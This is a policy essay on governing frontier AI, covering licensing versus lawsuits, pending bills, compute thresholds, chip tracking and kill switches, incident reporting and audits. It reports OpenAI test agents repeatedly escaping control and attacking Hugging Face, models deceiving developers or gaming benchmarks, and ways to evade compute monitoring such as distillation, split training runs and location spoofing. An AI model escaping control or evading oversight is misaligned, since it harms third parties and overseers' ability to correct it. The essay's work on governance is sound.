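With invented figures of *p* = 1%, *H* = $2 trillion, *W* = $500 billion and *q* = ½, the expected harm is $20 billion a year and the expected payment is $2.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would turn down a precaution that cost $3 billion a year, even if it prevented the disaster. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between expected harm and expected payment, but probably not for the largest disasters, which no insurer could cover either.

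Shavell also gave a reason to prefer lawsuits: companies often know much more than officials about their own risks, as frontier developers plainly do. Licensing is also harder on newcomers, because every applicant bears the cost, not just companies accused of harm, and that cost is a greater burden for a start-up than for OpenAI. Established companies might then help write licence conditions that only they can meet.

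New York exempts smaller companies, judged by revenue, but revenue is only a rough guide to danger. A start-up with enough investment could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. A licence fee would hardly matter to anyone who could afford to train such a model. Favouritism seems the more serious worry. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family had invested. A published standard and a right to go to court would make that harder.

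A licensing authority would have to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and there is no accepted test for this. Khan called the American approvals "almost vibes-based". OpenAI used its own framework to assess GPT-5.6 Sol and rated the model below its critical level for cyberattacks because, in trials on two web browsers, the model found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company admitted that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. An official given the same results would have had to trust OpenAI's framework or improvise another.

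This is probably the best argument against approving models one by one, at least for now. It is weaker against licensing developers, because an inspector can check many useful conditions without understanding the model. OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' chain of thought during the July tests, and an inspector could have found this out in an afternoon. Regulators in older industries also started with imperfect tests. The United States certified its first aircraft design in 1927. In 1938 it began requiring drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1962. The tests improved as regulators gained experience, but some of that experience came from disasters, which is a much worse way to learn if the disasters cannot be undone.

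### Suing afterwards

The alternative to licensing is to let developers go ahead and hold them responsible for what happens. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying this against OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has yet tested these allegations.

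Bonta's suit relies on two existing laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the old law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether a company has released a product, so the suit applies to laboratory conduct that neither the American nor the Chinese permission system covers.

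During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta complains that the company has otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

The penalties may not deter OpenAI. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But a court might count violations very differently. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants under this law and a related one, the judge counted more than 270,000 misleading communications and ordered the company to pay about $344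 million, which an appeal court later cut to $302 million. Bonta is also asking for restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The court orders he wants may matter more than the money. An order on how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would work much like the conditions of a developer's licence. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge with no AI inspectors would have to write and enforce it.

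Bonta sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit. The harm was limited, since the intruders reached five customer datasets and Hugging Face can be compensated. For an incident of this size, suing afterwards is reasonable and much simpler than creating a licensing authority. A lawsuit would be little use against a stolen model or an engineered disease, where four months would be far too late. A government could sensibly use both, with licences for the few activities that might cause irreversible harm and lawsuits for the rest.

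### The bills in Washington and London

Several members of Congress want to go further than Trump's order, but none of their bills has become law so far. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update reports that developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and that they could not deploy a model, even as an open-weight release, unless they complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

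These provisions require a developer to take part in the programme before deploying a model, but they fall short of licensing because the model doesn't have to pass. A developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the model. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer draft bill also includes an evaluation programme with mandatory participation, according to the contents list from her office.

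A draft bill by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would test the models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Whether that would affect a case like Bonta's, which rests on general business law, would depend on the wording.

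Anthropic has proposed a bill that would effectively let only the Commerce Department stop a model, and would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry, Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Under that ban, developers could not apply for permission to build superintelligence.

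Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September, citing the "rogue AI agent swarms". But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had warned against smothering American innovation, and that Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

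Britain has no licensing bill either. In July 2024 King Charles read out a promise, written by the new government's ministers, to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now a developer in Britain needs no permission to train a frontier model.

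## Monitoring computing power

An authority cannot refuse permission for a training run it does not know about. Many proposals for controlling AI start with the chips that do the training, because they are much harder to hide than software. The code fits on a laptop, and the finished model weights fit on a disk or two. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, and Nvidia is the leading supplier.

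### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models because it is physical, while anyone can copy the others. Most later proposals rely on this argument. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Sellers can deny access by declining to ship chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and the operations they perform.

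Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms make the fast memory they need. A government that wanted to track every new AI chip from production onward would have only a handful of factories to watch.

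Sastry and colleagues did not claim that monitoring computing power was enough to govern AI. Counting chips can show who is able to train a frontier model and roughly how large it could be, but not what the model will do. The argument therefore assumes that models needing more computing power are generally more dangerous.

### How long a training run takes

For a model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens, the six-operations rule gives a training compute of *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*. The time a run takes is

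time = *C* ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the speed the chips achieve as a share of their top speed. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%. Then 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 1,000 chips does 4 × 10¹⁷ per second and takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10²⁵.

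| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Newer, faster chips shorten all of these times, but the table still gives a rough idea of what a regulator would have to find. Training quickly requires a very large building, but a developer willing to wait could cross the lower threshold with a cluster that fits in an ordinary building.

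### Reporting above a threshold

The simplest technique is to require developers to report their own training runs. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules for choosing which companies to scrutinize more closely. Crossing a threshold is a reason to examine a model but does not show that the model is dangerous.

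The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The earlier trigger matters because a cluster of 100,000 chips crosses 10²⁵ on the third day. If developers always had two weeks from the crossing, a 29-day run could be more than half finished before the Commission heard about it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as Biden's revoked order did. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have used a training cost of $100 million.

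Reporting requirements already exist, and reports can reach officials before training starts. They miss developers who lie and those who train a dangerous model just below the computing threshold. The Commission can partly address the second problem by designating models below the threshold that it judges as capable as those above it, and by changing the threshold without a new act of parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes.

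An authority needs a second source of information to catch lies. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring reports from cloud providers as well as developers so that officials can compare them.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. A cloud company could find out who is renting thousands of chips, just as banks must find out who their customers are before handling large sums. Such checks would reveal a large customer that had reported nothing, but they would miss a developer with its own data centre, and probably one that hid behind shell companies or split its work among several providers.

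The United States now has a rule that requires some of these checks, although it wrote the rule to keep computing power from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

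The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

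"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

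The limit is fairly strict. The rule also counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading work across several sites. A customer renting from several unconnected providers might still be able to do so.

The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Because it applies based on nationality, an American company could rent 100,000 chips and train the most dangerous model yet built without triggering it. Since most frontier developers are American, an authority worried about loss of control would want to apply the same checks to domestic customers and then ask what the chips are for.

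### Finding out where the chips are

Customer checks rely on the chips being where the seller sent them. Smugglers have moved some to China, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026.

Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and it provides records for BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It said the aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

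The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, and light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a computer at a known location within one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can make it seem closer only if a nearby device answers in its place. Preventing that requires each chip to hold a secret digital key that is very hard to extract.

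Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Malaysia, or to confirm that a chip is in the right building.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half of one per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million using counts by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start. Even with full coverage, location checks would not show what a chip was computing.

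The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company statements, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods vary greatly in strength, because a company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also sign a false statement.

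In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about this, but its announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for rough location.

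The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just signalled his support for adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that they expected the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure's prospects look good. But Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking "or inventory monitoring", and the final wording could let companies choose inventory monitoring, the weaker option.

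### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could also help to enforce rules. One proposal is an offline licence, a digital permit that an authority signs and the chip checks. It would cover a fixed period or amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop when the permit ran out. The authority could then cut off a developer by declining to renew the permit, without sending anyone to the site.

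Other designs would limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would make a large cluster poor at training. Some would require several parties to consent before a large training run could start. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes using security features in chips to enforce hard caps on computation. Some designs would have the chip record its work so that an inspector could check it later.

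Unlike location checks, these mechanisms would provide the power to act. They would not cover the millions of chips that companies have already bought without them, and the owner of a new chip would have years alone with it to look for a way around the lock. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments relying on such devices to check on one another would lose confidence if they merely suspected that somebody had broken them.

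Nvidia objected in 2025 that a kill switch in every chip would help hackers. The concern is serious because anyone who stole the signing key for such a system might be able to shut down hospitals' computers along with a rogue model. Splitting the key among several institutions would reduce this danger but slow an emergency shutdown.

Many data-centre chips already have some of the parts, such as digital keys that prove a chip's identity. But no government required a licence to operate them in late 2026. Foster told reporters he would introduce a bill in the new year to require one, with a check before a chip could connect.

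### Inspectors and satellites

An authority that does not trust a developer's reports, or the chips themselves, can use satellites to look for data centres. Satellites find them mainly by their cooling equipment, since thousands of chips give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below it. A site of that size could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in 290. Satellites are therefore fairly good at finding anyone trying to cross California's threshold quickly, but they could easily miss a site with 1,000 chips, which would cross the European threshold in ten months.

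Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to test how much public information reveals about where chips are and who owns them. It located data centres holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 15%, and identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could certainly find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A hundred thousand of them would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, if somebody could gather them in one place.

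Satellite images cannot show what chips are computing, so inspectors have to go inside the data centers. They could measure power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one, and ask the developer to prove what it trained. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that developers save copies of the model weights at intervals during training. An inspector would then randomly select some of the intervals, repeat the computation, and check whether the results match the saved copies.

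The inspector would not need to repeat much of the run. If a developer had falsified 10% of the stretches and the inspector repeated 30 stretches at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But this only checks declared runs, so it would not catch a developer that declared one run honestly and did another on chips the inspector did not know about.

Private researchers already observe data centres by satellite. Export officials and Nvidia check whether some chips are at their declared sites. No government is known to inspect data centres routinely to find out which models they are training, and the methods for checking a whole training run remain proposals. Most treaties limiting training would rely mainly on such inspections.

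### Whether computing power tracks danger

Some evidence supports this premise. Developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more compute, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on frontier models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends compute thresholds as an indirect but objective measure that lets officials intervene early. It adds that tests of a finished model could not cover every danger.

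Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, thinks that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", a judgement that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a model needs *C*₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an equally capable model will need

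*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Barnett gives a range of estimates for *g* from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from work by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. For a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the results are:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
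| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the slowest rate of improvement in training efficiency, a developer could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model below the EU threshold a little over two years from now. At the fastest rate, this would be possible in about seven months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same effect with chips. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

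The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold every year, but companies often ask to raise it. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold also catches more models that are no longer near the frontier. Which way to move it depends on the danger. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen does not become less dangerous because better models exist, so for that risk the threshold should come down. There is a better case for raising it for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the newer models too, as Hugging Face did.

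Governments may slow efficiency gains by restricting chips, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined innovations in open frontier models and found that developing some of them took a great many operations. Many others did not, so chip restrictions are at best a partial answer to efficiency gains.

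Distillation is another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which takes much less computation than learning the same abilities from scratch. Lawmakers could add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, but a developer that had distilled a rival's model through its public website would not know how much compute the large model took. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for some purpose, raises a similar problem. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model could use fine-tuning to remove its safeguards without coming near any threshold.

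Heavy computation at the time of use is probably the largest gap. Many models now give better answers when given longer to work on a problem, without extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attaches any duty to computation at this stage. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Chips are usually less efficient at this work than at training, but even at 10% utilisation, 1,000 chips could produce about 50,000 tokens per second from a model with a trillion weights. That is about 40 tokens per second for each of 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in July. These are not OpenAI's figures, but on these assumptions a cluster much too small to train a frontier model quickly could run a great many agents.

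Running them is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Barnett concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing the training of dangerous models, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring every small cluster that could run it. This approach makes sense for models that do not exist yet, but it would not have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already trained their models.

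Finally, a developer could spread a training run over many sites. A hundred data centres with 1,000 chips each have the same total speed as one with 100,000, but each site would use only about a megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably detect. The chips would spend more time waiting for data from other sites, so the run would take longer than 29 days. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the steady exchange of data such a run needs, but admits that a competent developer might disguise this traffic.

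Thresholds are still useful as an easy way to identify the few companies training the largest models, which are likely to meet new dangers first. But falling below a threshold is poor evidence that a company is safe. A sensible law would consider compute alongside other reasons for scrutiny, such as test results and the number of agents a company runs, and would let officials change the threshold quickly.

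### The privacy objection

Data-centre chips also process medical records, private messages and companies' secret plans. An authority that could see what every chip was doing would have a powerful tool for surveillance, and one that could switch chips off could use that against its critics. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using computing power to govern AI, list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power among the risks of this approach. They also warn that heavy-handed controls would push other countries to build their own chips outside the system.

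They reply that monitoring can leave out most computing and most information. They would exempt small clusters and ordinary computers, use methods that reveal as little as possible, and reserve controls for dangers serious enough to justify acting in advance. An authority could learn the size of a training run without reading the data, just as an electricity company can measure how much power a household uses without hearing its conversations.

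The reply is convincing for compute reports and for the location of large clusters, because neither requires looking at a customer's files. It is less convincing for inspections to find out what a particular program is doing, especially when a model is in use and the same chips may be serving millions of people. Researchers are working on ways to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but governments cannot yet rely on these methods at this scale.

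The exemption for small clusters is also safe only as long as dangerous models need large ones. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that now takes 100,000 chips one month to train would need only 1,000 chips for the same time in a little over four years. If efficiency rose 60-fold every year, the same reduction would take about 13 months. An authority would then have to extend its monitoring to universities, hospitals and small companies, or accept that it could no longer monitor everyone able to train such a model.

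## Disclosure, incident reports and independent checks

Counting chips can show who is able to train a frontier model, but the developer holds most of the evidence about what the model does, including how often it has broken out of its limits. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own statements, on reports required by law, or on examining the evidence themselves.

### Three grades of knowledge

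Voluntary disclosure by a developer is the weakest source of information, because the company chooses the subject and the wording and can leave out whatever it likes. Mandatory reporting is more useful because a law sets the questions and punishes silence or lies, although the company still writes the answers. Independent checks are the strongest source, because people outside the company examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

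In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, the evaluator whose staff had investigated the Hugging Face incident, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

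Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. California forbids frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risks (AI Safety Newsletter, *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*), but that does little about a statement that is true but imprecise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That doubt would have been hard to raise from the public version alone.

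### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to report to a public authority, though New York's does not apply until January.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
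| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; many duties only with revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What counts as an incident | Injury after tampering with a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model evading its developer's safeguards by deception | Nearly the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
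| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal deployment | Yes, through incident reports and regular risk summaries | Largely as in California | Partly; mainly models meant for the EU market |

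New York's law resembles California's because of a late rewrite. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with SB 53 and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of writing and enforcing detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The fines in the legislature's original bill were ten times as high. The amendments kept New York's shorter deadline, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that such differences between states are in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

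In Europe the deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing these dates.

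Only the European fines are likely to worry a large developer. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine would be €300 million.

California does better on internal deployment, which the American and Chinese approval systems largely miss. When large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, they must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. The report otherwise contains only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description in plain language. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of an incident that the public does not. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary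 that does not identify the companies.

New York also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This is a sensible way to strengthen voluntary statements, because it makes them legally binding, but it could also tempt companies to promise less.

### Near misses and late reports

These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control among the incidents a developer must report, but only if it leads to serious harm such as injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which lawyers could dispute at length. The law may well not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more losses of control it later disclosed to California's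 attorney general.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report near misses and their own mistakes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI would give regulators many more cases to learn from before serious damage occurs. However, it would shield some carelessness from punishment, so it would suit minor escapes better than attacks on other people's computers.

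*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes New York's 72-hour deadline as running from when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred, so a developer that is slow to detect or judge a problem gets more time. OpenAI's agents were already taking Hugging Face's data on 11 July, but OpenAI did not link them to the incident until 20 July. If the incident had qualified, a 72-hour deadline from that date would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

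A law could instead count the reporting deadline from the first serious alert. Officials would receive many false alarms, but they might hear of an attack in time to warn the victim.

Britain has no such duty for frontier developers. In September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reports, of independent verification and of any legal power to examine a model, so AISI still depends on companies' cooperation.

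### How an independent check works

An independent check is an examination of a model or developer by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs. Evaluators need access to the model, often with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do if a customer or thief bypassed those safeguards. They test it for abilities that people could use to cause harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and compare its results with an expert's or with a danger threshold. The score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since someone with better tools or more patience might get better results from it.

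Evaluators also need the model's full reasoning records. Developers often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out the sentence in which a model decides to cheat. Finally, evaluators need access to the company's documents and staff. The documents let them audit whether the company follows its safety framework, and an engineer can often explain in a few minutes why the records look odd.

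METR's examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026 was one of the deepest so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys and data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

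Preparing for an independent check can uncover incidents before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems, and in July it disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

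### Levels of assurance

"Independently checked" can describe very different amounts of work. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, and the reviewers disclosed their terms. But a reader who saw only a headline about an outside review would not know how little the reviewers had been able to examine.

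Accountants deal with this by grading their conclusions. Under limited assurance, an auditor reports only that nothing seemed wrong. Under reasonable assurance, which takes much more work, the auditor states that the accounts are sound. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a similar scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which was close to best practice at the time. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

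Reading one document would barely qualify for the lowest level. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic went considerably further but still fell well short of the highest level. A law could require higher levels as a company's models become more dangerous.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science cannot yet support the AI audits being discussed. Accountants can audit a company because rules specify what its accounts should contain. She says AI has no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. She would rather companies published their evidence so that many researchers could debate it and work out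 the standards.

Cotra seems right about alignment, where an assurance level could look more precise than it is. The objection is much weaker for procedures, because an auditor can check them without a theory of alignment.

### Inspectors inside laboratories

In his published guardrails, Burnham asks only that independent experts be able to check developers. He went a little further when speaking to the Liaison Committee, describing experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published the same day in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

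American nuclear power is the obvious comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. The plant must give them an office and let them move around as freely as regular employees, and managers may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors work for the government, which moves them to another plant after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

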